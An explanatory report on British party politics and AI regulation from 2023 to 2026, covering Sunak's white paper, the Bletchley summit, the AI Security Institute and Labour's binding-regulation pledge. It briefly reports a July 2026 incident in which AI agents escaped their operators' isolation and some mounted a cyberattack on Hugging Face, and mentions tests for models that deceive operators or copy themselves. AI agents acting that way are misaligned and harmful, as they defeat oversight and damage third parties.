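# AI risk in British party politics, 2023 to 2026

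## British parties, Parliament and the terms of the AI debate

The dangers of artificial intelligence became a subject of British party politics in 2023. That November, Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted governments and AI companies at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By 4 December 2026, Labour was on its second prime minister since the election, and the government had still not introduced a bill to impose those rules.

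In the meantime Britain relies on two arrangements. The first is sector-based regulation, in which existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator covers medical AI, for example, and the financial regulator covers AI in banks. The second is voluntary testing of the most powerful models by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Sunak's government founded as the AI Safety Institute and Labour renamed in February 2025. AISI tests these models for dangerous abilities, often before their developers release them, and advises ministers on its findings. Developers choose whether to give it access, and it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release.

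### Frontier AI and three kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike systems that do one job, such as reading X-rays, the same frontier model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a chemistry paper. A handful of companies, most of them American, make these models. In the summer of 2026 the newest included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, and the US government temporarily limited access to both, which alarmed Europeans, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

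The definition of a frontier model changes with the technology, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable three years later. This makes it difficult to draft a law, which has to specify whom it binds. The European Union's AI Act uses a numerical threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. A British bill would need its own test.

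Politicians use "AI risk" for at least three different things.

- **Loss of human control.** An AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, and people cannot correct it or shut it down. In the most far-reaching version the system is a superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in most intellectual work. Some researchers expect the route there to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement.
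- **Misuse.** The system does what its user asks, and the user wants to make a weapon or break into a computer network.
- **Everyday harms.** These come from ordinary use and many are already here: a recruitment tool that marks down women, a job that disappears, a novelist whose books a company used for training without asking.

Loss of control, misuse and everyday harms also call for different remedies. People who fear loss of control usually want duties on the developer, before release or even before training. Misuse also calls for safeguards in the model, but the criminal law can reach the user as well. Most everyday harms arise when an employer, a bank or a publisher uses a system, and equality, employment and copyright law already apply there. So an MP who votes for stronger copyright protection has not taken a view on whether AI might escape human control, and a minister who points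 to sector regulators has addressed everyday harms much better than loss of control.

These groups are easy to confuse. When Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was promoted in July 2026, he wrote that the risks were real and that the public was right to worry "for jobs, for the pace of change", as quoted in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Jobs belong to the third group, but the pace of change could belong to any of them. A campaigner against superintelligence and a call-centre worker worried about their job could both think he agreed with them.

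Misuse and loss of control can also overlap in practice. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) found a way to communicate with one another, although their operators had meant to isolate them. They exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq. The attack caused the kind of damage people associate with misuse, but the agents had escaped their operators' control.

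### The parties and their strength

Britain elects 650 MPs to the House of Commons, one for each constituency, and the candidate with the most votes wins. This system can turn a modest lead in votes into a large majority of seats. In 2024 Labour won 411 seats with the smallest share of the vote of any majority government since records of the popular vote began in 1830. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing party, came third in votes and won five seats.

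Five parties matter most for AI policy. The last column below gives voting intentions from an October 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,109 adults, reported in Nation.Cymru's *Reform slips to third as Labour records biggest Ipsos poll lead*.

| Party | Leader | Seats won, July 2024 | Seats, 2 November 2026 | Ipsos, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Andy Burnham | 411 | 404 | 32% |
| Conservative | Kemi Badenoch | 121 | 118 | 24% |
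| Liberal Democrats | Ed Davey | 72 | 71 | 9% |
| Reform UK | Nigel Farage | 5 | 8 | 20% |
| Greens (England and Wales) | Zack Polanski | 4 | 5 | 8% |

The Scottish National Party has eight seats. Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, won seven but does not take them up. Smaller parties and independents hold most of the others.

Seat numbers have barely changed since the election, but the polls have shifted sharply. Reform was leading by spring 2025. The Greens rose after Polanski became leader that September, and in February 2026 they took the Manchester seat of Gorton and Denton from Labour. Labour's heavy losses in the 2026 local elections set off a crisis in the party. Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June, and Burnham, until then mayor of Greater Manchester, won the party leadership on 17 July and became prime minister three days later. There was no general election, because the leader of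 the majority party can take over as prime minister without one. Labour has since regained the lead in the polls, though Keiran Pedley of Ipsos warned against overreacting to a single survey.

No opposition party can put its AI policy into law before the next election, which must take place by 15 August 2029, unless ministers adopt it or a large number of Labour MPs rebel. The Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?* put the government's working majority at 167 on 24 August 2026, with 403 Labour MPs able to vote against 236 others. More than 80 Labour MPs would have to join every opposition and independent MP to defeat the government, so Labour's backbenchers (MPs who hold no government post) have more leverage than the Conservative front bench.

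### Who has held the AI brief

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in February 2023, was responsible for AI until July 2026. Its head was a secretary of state, a top-ranking minister with a seat in the Cabinet.

| Prime minister | Minister with the AI brief | Post | In post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak (Conservative), October 2022 to July 2024 | Michelle Donelan | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | 7 February 2023 to 5 July 2024 |
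| Keir Starmer (Labour), July 2024 to July 2026 | Peter Kyle | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | July 2024 to September 2025 |
| Keir Starmer (Labour) | Liz Kendall | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026 |
| Andy Burnham (Labour), since 20 July 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | Minister of State (Minister for Artificial Intelligence) | Since 20 July 2026 |

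Donelan was on leave from 28 April to 20 July 2023, according to her official biography, *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan*, and returned well before the Bletchley summit. Kyle left to become business secretary in the reshuffle after Angela Rayner resigned as deputy prime minister, according to UKTN's *Who is new Tech Secretary Liz Kendall?* (2025). Kendall's dates come from *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP*. She had no successor because Burnham abolished the post along with the department.

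DSIT's work went to three departments. Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. According to the government's fact sheet of 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other government departments. Heloise Dunlop called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*.

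The press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*, issued two days after the fact sheet, gave AISI's new home as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This is compatible with the fact sheet's description, since the new office combines the prime minister's staff at No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. It also houses a new AI Taskforce, which Narayan leads and Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs. The Taskforce's stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. It is linked to safety partly through Jade Leung, who became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce on 23 September, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

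Narayan had been a junior minister in DSIT since September 2025, and his brief as *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)* already included AISI. He still ranks below a secretary of state, but he is the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

Kanishka Narayan now works for two departments. His official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists "AI strategy" and AISI under the Cabinet Office, and "AI policy", data centres and semiconductors under BIST. Neither list mentions legislation, so it is unclear which department would write a frontier AI bill.

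### How a promise becomes law

A law of this kind normally starts in a manifesto, the programme a party publishes before an election. No court will enforce a manifesto, but by convention the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, does not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. This matters because no party has a majority in the Lords. Burnham inherited Labour's 2024 manifesto along with its Commons majority.

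The King's Speech sets out the laws that ministers intend to pass in the coming session of Parliament. Ministers write it, and the monarch reads it at the opening of the session. Sessions usually last about a year but can be much longer. Naming a bill in the speech is a firmer commitment than saying that ministers will "seek" to legislate, but neither obliges the government to produce a bill. Ministers can also introduce bills that the speech left out.

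The government usually consults before it legislates on technical subjects. It publishes proposals, invites companies, academics and the public to respond over some weeks or months, and then publishes its reply. No general law requires it to consult on a bill, and nothing sets a deadline for finishing a consultation, so it can use one either to prepare legislation or to delay acting on a promise. It is hard for outsiders to tell which it is doing until a bill appears.

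The bill itself then goes through these stages in the Commons, or in the Lords if it starts there:

1. First reading, a formality that puts the bill on the record.
2. Second reading, a debate and vote on the principle.
3. Committee stage, where members go through the text line by line.
4. Report stage, where the whole House can amend it again.
5. Third reading, the final vote.

The other House repeats the process. If the two disagree on the text, the bill passes back and forth until they agree. The Lords can delay most bills that start in the Commons by about a year but cannot block them for good. After royal assent the bill becomes an Act, though some of its duties may not take effect until further regulations are made. Even a government with the text of a frontier AI law ready would therefore probably need several months to pass it.

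### What MPs and peers can do without the government

An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. In the Commons, the bills with the best chance of becoming law come from a ballot each session, which gives 20 MPs priority for debate on a small number of Fridays. Opponents can block a bill by talking until time runs out. Stopping them takes the votes of at least 100 MPs, and most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays. A ten-minute-rule bill has less chance of becoming law. An MP gets ten minutes in a busy part of the week to argue for a new law, and one opponent may reply. If the House agrees, the bill joins the queue behind those from the ballot, and hardly any get further. MPs use the procedure mainly to win publicity and to show who supports an idea. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, used a private member's bill to propose a single AI regulator, but the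 government kept to sector-based regulation.

Amending a government bill is often more promising, because ministers want the bill to pass and have already found time for it. The amendment has to fall within the bill's subject, so members who want AI rules look for a bill on a related subject. In 2026 they chose the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the defences of 12 infrastructure sectors. Lord Holmes proposed 48 amendments, and Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, proposed three concerning statutory powers for AISI, by Mondaq's account. The government proposed 64 of its own. DSIT, the bill's sponsor, closed halfway through the process, and the culture department took the bill over. Peers can pass amendments like these against the government's wishes, but the Commons can remove them, and normally will if ministers ask, because the government has a working majority of 167.

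Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that investigate a subject and report on it. They cannot make law, but they can call ministers and company executives to answer questions in public. By convention the government replies to a report within about two months, though it may simply reject it. Some committees include both MPs and peers. One of these, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, questioned Narayan on 25 February 2026 for its inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and non-party members attended.

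## The Conservative case under Rishi Sunak

Rishi Sunak's government never introduced a frontier AI bill, and its ministers defended that as a deliberate choice. They thought nobody yet understood the most powerful models well enough to write good law, so the state should first learn to measure what the models could do. They also believed Britain could lead by bringing other governments and AI companies together, since AI crosses national borders.

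Sunak's government was already reluctant to legislate on AI when he grew more concerned about extreme risks during 2023. He had to fit that concern around a policy his government had published.

### The March 2023 white paper

A white paper sets out government policy, often ahead of a bill. Michelle Donelan presented this one to Parliament on 29 March 2023, and wrote in her foreword that the government did not initially intend to legislate. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) instead gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

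- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to later give regulators a duty to "have due regard" to them, but said they would drop the idea if regulators managed well without it. They ruled out a new AI regulator. A central team in government would look for risks that fell between regulators' remits and help regulators act consistently.

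This approach rested on the view that the danger of an AI system depends on its use. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when summarising a long article than when giving medical advice. A rule for all chatbots would burden both uses, whereas a health regulator could deal with the medical use. She also presented this flexibility as a benefit of leaving the European Union.

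Officials knew that the argument worked less well for a general-purpose model. They wrote that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. They still judged specific action "premature", because it might stifle innovation. They raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models above a certain size, which the government could measure by the computing power used in training. Existential risk was among the "high impact but low probability" risks that the central team would monitor.

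### How Sunak's emphasis changed

In April 2023 Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are general-purpose systems, such as large language models, that companies can adapt to many tasks.) The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about growth. The money would pay for infrastructure and AI for public services, and give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. The announcement also discussed safety, largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

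A month later Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). At the end of May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak quoted it in his main speech on the subject that autumn.

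By June the taskforce was chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. Its new priority was safety research ahead of an international summit. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and ministers gave him the kind of delegated authority that the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce had. AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

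The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the laboratory heads and the researchers influenced Sunak. The official account of the May meeting lists the subjects but does not record who argued what. The change itself is not in dispute. Viscount Camrose, the junior minister for AI, told the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee in November that the white paper's tone had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", though he insisted that its content had not (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

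### The speech of 26 October 2023

Sunak made his fullest case in a speech at the Royal Society in London, a week before the summit. On the same day, the government published its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) began with the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Sunak said that in the "most unlikely but extreme" cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

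Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over the risk, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that action was still justified because the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves giving warnings. Forecasts in this field deserve caution. Lionel Tarassenko, the Oxford engineer who later proposed statutory powers for AISI in the Lords, responded in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is "a very inexact process".

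Sunak then argued for government testing. He said that only the developers were checking their models for danger, that they were competing to build the best ones fastest, and that even they did not always know what a model might become capable of. He argued that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. He concluded that the state needed its own experts and announced an AI Safety Institute to employ them.

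Sunak did not want a law, however. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly because his government favoured innovation by default. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

The case for testing is in tension with the case against a law. If competition makes companies poor judges of their own products, it may also make them unwilling to allow outside tests that could delay a release. Sunak answered that the companies had already given Britain privileged access, which was a reasonable point in 2023 but did not guarantee access in later years.

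His argument from ignorance is a good reason not to fix detailed technical standards for a technology that changes every few months. It is much weaker against requiring companies to report large training runs or hand over models for testing, because these duties would help the government to learn. Officials had raised such a reporting duty in the white paper seven months earlier.

### The Bletchley summit

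Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Some people wanted to exclude China, but Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out one of the world's leading AI powers.

On the first day, the governments agreed a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it they recognised two sources of danger from frontier models, deliberate misuse and problems of control, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that the most significant capabilities of these models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed everyday concerns such as bias, privacy and fairness.

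The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which they accepted might differ. They set no limits on AI development and created no means of enforcement. The Declaration's importance was diplomatic, because the United States and China had both signed the same description of the danger.

A smaller group dealt with testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the European Union, but not China, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and that testing should take place both before and after release.

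In that statement, the companies did not commit to submitting any particular model, allowing a minimum time for tests or holding back a model that did badly. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated the models developed in their own countries. Since most frontier developers are American, this gave Britain no right to examine most of the models it wanted to.

Before the summit, Donelan asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. The summit also led to an international report on the state of the science. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had agreed to lead it.

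### The founding of AISI

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day. It took over the taskforce's safety research and model testing, while the work on public services and national AI capability stayed in DSIT (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, Civil Service World). The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to partner with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

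Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Besides testing models, it would carry out safety research and share information with other governments, companies and researchers. Its early tests would cover four areas:

- **Misuse:** whether a model could help someone to commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or spread disinformation on a large scale.
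- **Effects on society:** bias, manipulation, invasion of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **Safeguards:** how easily an attacker could get round a model's protections. Donelan's department admitted that current ones could not stop a determined attacker.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

The department gave the institute no say over model releases and said the institute would not certify any model as safe. If the institute found a dangerous capability, it could raise it with the developer.

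Camrose told the Lords committee that AISI would have about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, some £400 million in total, provided it continued to show its worth. Ministers could reasonably point to AISI as an achievement, because Sunak had hired people to understand frontier models while other governments talked about doing so.

### The conditions for a law

In February 2024 the government replied to the public consultation on its white paper and went further than it had before. Its response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once understanding of the risks had matured. It also conceded that sector-based regulation might miss significant risks from the most capable general-purpose models and leave their developers unaccountable. It recognised limits to voluntary measures too, because commercial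 incentives did not always match the public good and voluntary promises would become harder to police if more companies built such models.

Ministers now described what binding rules might look like. They would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which officials would identify by the computing power used in training and by tests of their capabilities. The duties might cover risk management, company governance and openness about training data. Officials had not yet decided when, if ever, the state should be able to pause a model's development.

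Ministers would consider legislation only if all of these conditions held:

1. Existing measures no longer dealt adequately with the risks.
2. The government had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. Ministers lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.
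5. Ministers were confident that binding rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

This was a change from March 2023, when ministers had called action on these models premature. But they gave no figure, date or event that would show when a condition had been met, and they would decide that themselves. They had also come close to saying that one condition was already met, writing in the same document that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the developers of the most powerful models. A minister could have used the list to justify either passing a law within months or waiting for years.

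### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, largely online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. This time companies made more specific promises, and sixteen of them, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories.

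Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, gives the main terms. Each company promised to:

- publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models
- define the thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it
- explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds
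- not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them
- make people inside the company responsible for this work and give them enough resources
- be open about how it was carrying out the commitments.

The companies were to publish details of their thresholds before a further summit in France in early 2025.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model went well beyond the Bletchley testing statement. It covered development, for which a safety test just before release would come too late. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and breaking the commitments carried no legal penalty.

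### The critics and the government's replies

Many critics thought Sunak was neglecting harms that AI was already causing. Unions and other experts said his light-touch approach failed to protect workers from exploitation, according to the Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023). The Institute for Government (2023) contrasted his activity abroad on future risks with his light touch at home. Even the employers' organisation, the CBI (2023), which was glad he would not rush to regulate, wanted him to balance the frontier work with "immediate effective governance" of AI.

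Camrose replied that safety and innovation were not alternatives, because people would not adopt AI unless it deserved their trust. Ministers could also point out that AISI's remit included bias and other social harms, and that sector-based regulation was meant for everyday uses of AI. These points rebutted the charge of indifference better than they addressed the workers' concerns. In February 2024 the government itself described an imaginary job applicant, Ms Smith, whom a biased recruitment tool had rejected. It explained that it can be hard under equality law to hold anyone responsible except the employer using the tool, even when the fault lies in a model that a foreign company built. Testing by AISI might reveal the bias, but it would not give Ms Smith a claim against the developer.

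Others accused Sunak of deferring to Silicon Valley. On the evening the summit ended, he interviewed Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, on a stage in London. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, accused him of "fanboying" because his questions were so warm. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made a more serious complaint in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023). He called the idea that nobody understood AI well enough to regulate it "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

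The government's best defence was the institute, since companies seldom welcome officials who look for faults in their products. Hogarth had also agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. Donelan was less persuasive in February 2024. She cited the support of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence for the government's approach, but companies can be expected to like a policy that places no new legal duties on them.

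People who worried mainly about everyday uses of AI also criticised the lack of a law. *Regulating AI in the UK*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found that many regulators would be unable to make companies comply with all five principles, and that some sectors had no regulator to apply them. It recommended giving the principles a statutory basis. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that companies wanted more clarity and oversight than he was offering. Ministers responded with £10 million for regulators' AI expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans by 30 April 2024. This would help regulators that lacked skills, but it gave no new legal powers to those that needed them.

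### Sunak's project or his party's?

There is more evidence for Sunak's personal commitment than for his party's. The taskforce reported to him, he met the laboratory heads, and in his October speech he said he would have preferred to talk about AI's opportunities but that it was right to address people's fears. Some commentators on the political right, who were not speaking for Conservative MPs, were unconvinced. Heale (2023) joked in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, an article in the conservative magazine the Spectator, that "Dr Doom" would suit Sunak as a nickname. The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs warned in *AI overregulation risks human progress* (2023) that "fear mongering" could damage a young industry.

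Sunak's ministers supported him in public. The Cabinet discussed AI in April 2023 and agreed that it needed regulation that protected people without preventing innovation. In her foreword to AISI's founding paper, Donelan quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. But ministers have to defend government policy even if they disagree with it, and Conservative MPs never had to vote on a frontier AI bill.

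The party and its leader probably contributed different parts of the policy. The preference for existing regulators over new law had been published before Sunak began to speak about extinction, and it fitted what Conservatives had long said about business and about leaving the EU. Sunak had much more to do with the summit and the safety institute. He called a general election on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, and lost office before his government had decided whether its conditions for a law had been met.

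## What the parties promised at the 2024 general election

At the July 2024 election Labour promised binding rules for frontier AI developers, and the Conservatives did not. The disagreement was mostly about timing. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), Sunak accepted at the end of the Bletchley summit that AI would probably need "binding" rules, but he wanted to move quickly without legislation. Labour wanted a law urgently, though it softened its plans between the summer of 2023 and the election.

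### Labour's plans in opposition

Labour made its first and strictest proposal in June 2023, when Lucy Powell, the shadow culture secretary, argued that developers should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. She suggested that, as with medicines and nuclear power, licences could be issued by an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Labour at the time called the government's AI strategy "already out of date", little more than two months after the white paper.

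Under a licensing system, officials can refuse permission before the work starts. This addresses the fear of losing control of AI, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the laboratory before its release. But officials would have to judge a system that nobody has built yet, and a start-up would find the process harder to afford than Google would. The political reception was cool. The Spectator's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023) complained that the opposition needed more of a story than "we would do this better".

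Peter Kyle took over the technology brief that September and proposed duties on developers instead. On 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit, he set out what a Labour government would require of them. The Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) listed three requirements:

- report to the authorities before training a model above a certain level of capability
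- test models for safety under independent oversight
- protect them with strong information security.

Security belongs on the list because someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. The other two duties resembled those in an order President Biden had signed three days earlier, which required American developers to notify their government of the largest training runs and share their safety test results. Kyle said the United States and the EU had left Sunak behind, and called him an "inaction man".

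The reporting duty had a practical flaw, because a developer cannot be sure whether a model will cross a capability threshold until it has trained the model. The law would need something officials can measure in advance, such as the computing power used in training, which Sunak's officials had suggested in the white paper.

Kyle's main argument for the duties was the danger of misuse. According to the Morning Star, he said that unchecked models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and "help terrorists build weapons". Michelle Donelan made a stronger claim about the danger, although it was Kyle's party that wanted a law. She said that losing control of AI worried her most because it would have the gravest consequences.

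In February 2024 Kyle told the BBC that he wanted to make the Bletchley testing agreement a legal requirement, so that companies would have to share their test data with the government. He was visiting the United States that week to meet officials and technology executives. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* reported that Labour still planned to require companies to give notice of powerful new systems and to test them under independent oversight. Kyle compared AI with social media, where he thought politicians, regulators and companies had all failed.

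Kyle made his last statement before the manifesto at London Tech Week on 12 June. Davies (2024), in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, reported that Kyle would keep AISI and "put it on a statutory footing", meaning that Parliament would establish it by law. AISI was then part of DSIT, and ministers could have closed or reorganised it without asking Parliament. Kyle also promised a law requiring frontier laboratories to release their safety data.

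But Kyle told his audience of investors and executives that Labour did not "seek to disrupt the voluntary code". The law would maintain standards that companies had already accepted and apply them to new entrants. Davies's short news story did not mention advance notice of training or independent oversight, though Kyle may have. Still, Kyle was now presenting the law as a backstop to the voluntary system, whereas a year earlier Powell had wanted developers to ask permission.

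### How Labour's plan differed from Sunak's

Sunak relied on companies agreeing to let AISI test their models, whereas Kyle would have required them to share their test results. The difference might have been small for a company that was already cooperating, but it would have mattered more if a company withdrew its cooperation or a new developer had never signed an agreement.

The case for Kyle's approach is that under a voluntary system, the careless developers who most need checking may not volunteer for testing. Careful developers who do volunteer are then at a disadvantage if testing delays their products. Sunak's ministers had accepted part of this argument in February 2024.

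The argument for Sunak's voluntary approach is that compulsion could worsen the relationship between AISI and the companies. Companies had given AISI early access partly because its staff were useful to them and had no power to punish them. Under a legal duty, a company's lawyers might hand over only what the Act required. Kyle's assurance that he would not disrupt the voluntary code suggests he took this possibility seriously.

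Neither man proposed giving officials a clear power to stop a release. Kyle's reporting duty would have given the government advance notice of a powerful model, and his testing duty would have produced evidence about it. Ministers would still have needed a further power to act on alarming evidence.

### The manifestos compared

The Liberal Democrats, the Conservatives, the Greens and Labour published their manifestos on consecutive days in June, and this section covers them in that order. Vote for Policies' *2024 UK general election manifestos* (2024) lists the dates.

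| Party | Rules promised on AI | Who would have to follow them | Dangers mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats, 10 June | A regulatory framework for AI across all sectors | Developers and users, including public bodies | Bias, inaccuracy and loss of privacy; common international standards for assessing AI risk |
| Conservatives, 11 June | No new law on frontier developers | No one | AI safety, in general terms |
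| Greens, 12 June | Precautionary regulation, aligned with Europe's | Developers and users | Discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to workers and artists; future risks in general terms |
| Labour, 13 June | "Binding regulation" of frontier developers; a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes | A "handful of companies"; for the ban, anyone who makes the images | Sexually explicit deepfakes |

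Labour's manifesto did not mention extreme risk from AI, although Kyle had spoken of terrorist weapons seven months earlier. In their main passage on AI, the Conservatives compared it to the steam engine and electricity and did not repeat Sunak's warning that humanity might lose control of it. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) reported that AI featured heavily in the Conservative manifesto and that the party cited its record of "leading global work on AI safety". Sunak's ministers had described in February what binding rules might look like, but the party did not present that work to voters.

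The Conservatives were more specific than Labour about computing power. They promised to continue investing more than £1.5 billion in large computing clusters, to exploit AI and to support research into its safe use. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, had announced all of this money the previous autumn. Labour promised to remove planning barriers to data centres and to support the AI sector through its industrial strategy, but set aside no money for computing.

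Both parties wanted more AI in public services. ITPro's *Conservative Party outlines tech sector plans in new manifesto* reports that the Conservatives promised to double "digital and AI expertise" in the civil service and use AI to free up health workers' time. They also promised technology to speed up the reading of hospital scans. Labour planned to double the number of NHS CT and MRI scanners, at a cost of £250 million in 2028–29, and argued that scanners with built-in AI find small tumours faster. It also promised a National Data Library to bring together existing research programmes and support public services.

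The other parties offered less on AI. According to HEPI's *The political parties' manifesto commitments on higher education*, the SNP's only commitment on research was to prioritise it along with investment in AI. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, promised more public investment in research and wanted Wales to control its own share, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of all other 2024 party manifestos* (2024). Reform UK's programme, published on 17 June, focused on immigration, tax cuts and ending net zero targets.

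### Labour's promise of binding regulation

The Labour Party's *Change* (2024) covers frontier AI in half a sentence, promising "binding regulation" for the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, so that AI is safe to develop and use. The rest of the sentence promises to ban sexually explicit deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people.

The most important word in Labour's pledge is "binding", which rules out another set of voluntary promises. Since AISI had no legal powers, Labour could hardly keep the pledge without an Act of Parliament. The party also promised to regulate companies that develop models, so the rules could apply before a product went on sale. Because the pledge was in the manifesto, a bill to carry it out would also have some protection in the Lords.

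Labour's manifesto did not say what the companies would have to do, who would check on them or what would happen if they refused. A minister could therefore keep the promise with a strong law or a very weak one, since even a duty to publish an annual safety report would be binding regulation. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a law firm's commentary, noted that, outside the manifesto, the party had promised to put the voluntary safety commitments into law and make developers release their safety data.

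Labour also did not define the "handful". Akin's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that nobody had confirmed which companies it meant. Sixteen companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May. If Labour meant only the leading five or six, its law would cover fewer companies than the voluntary system it was supposed to strengthen, and would do little about the new entrants that Kyle had mentioned the day before.

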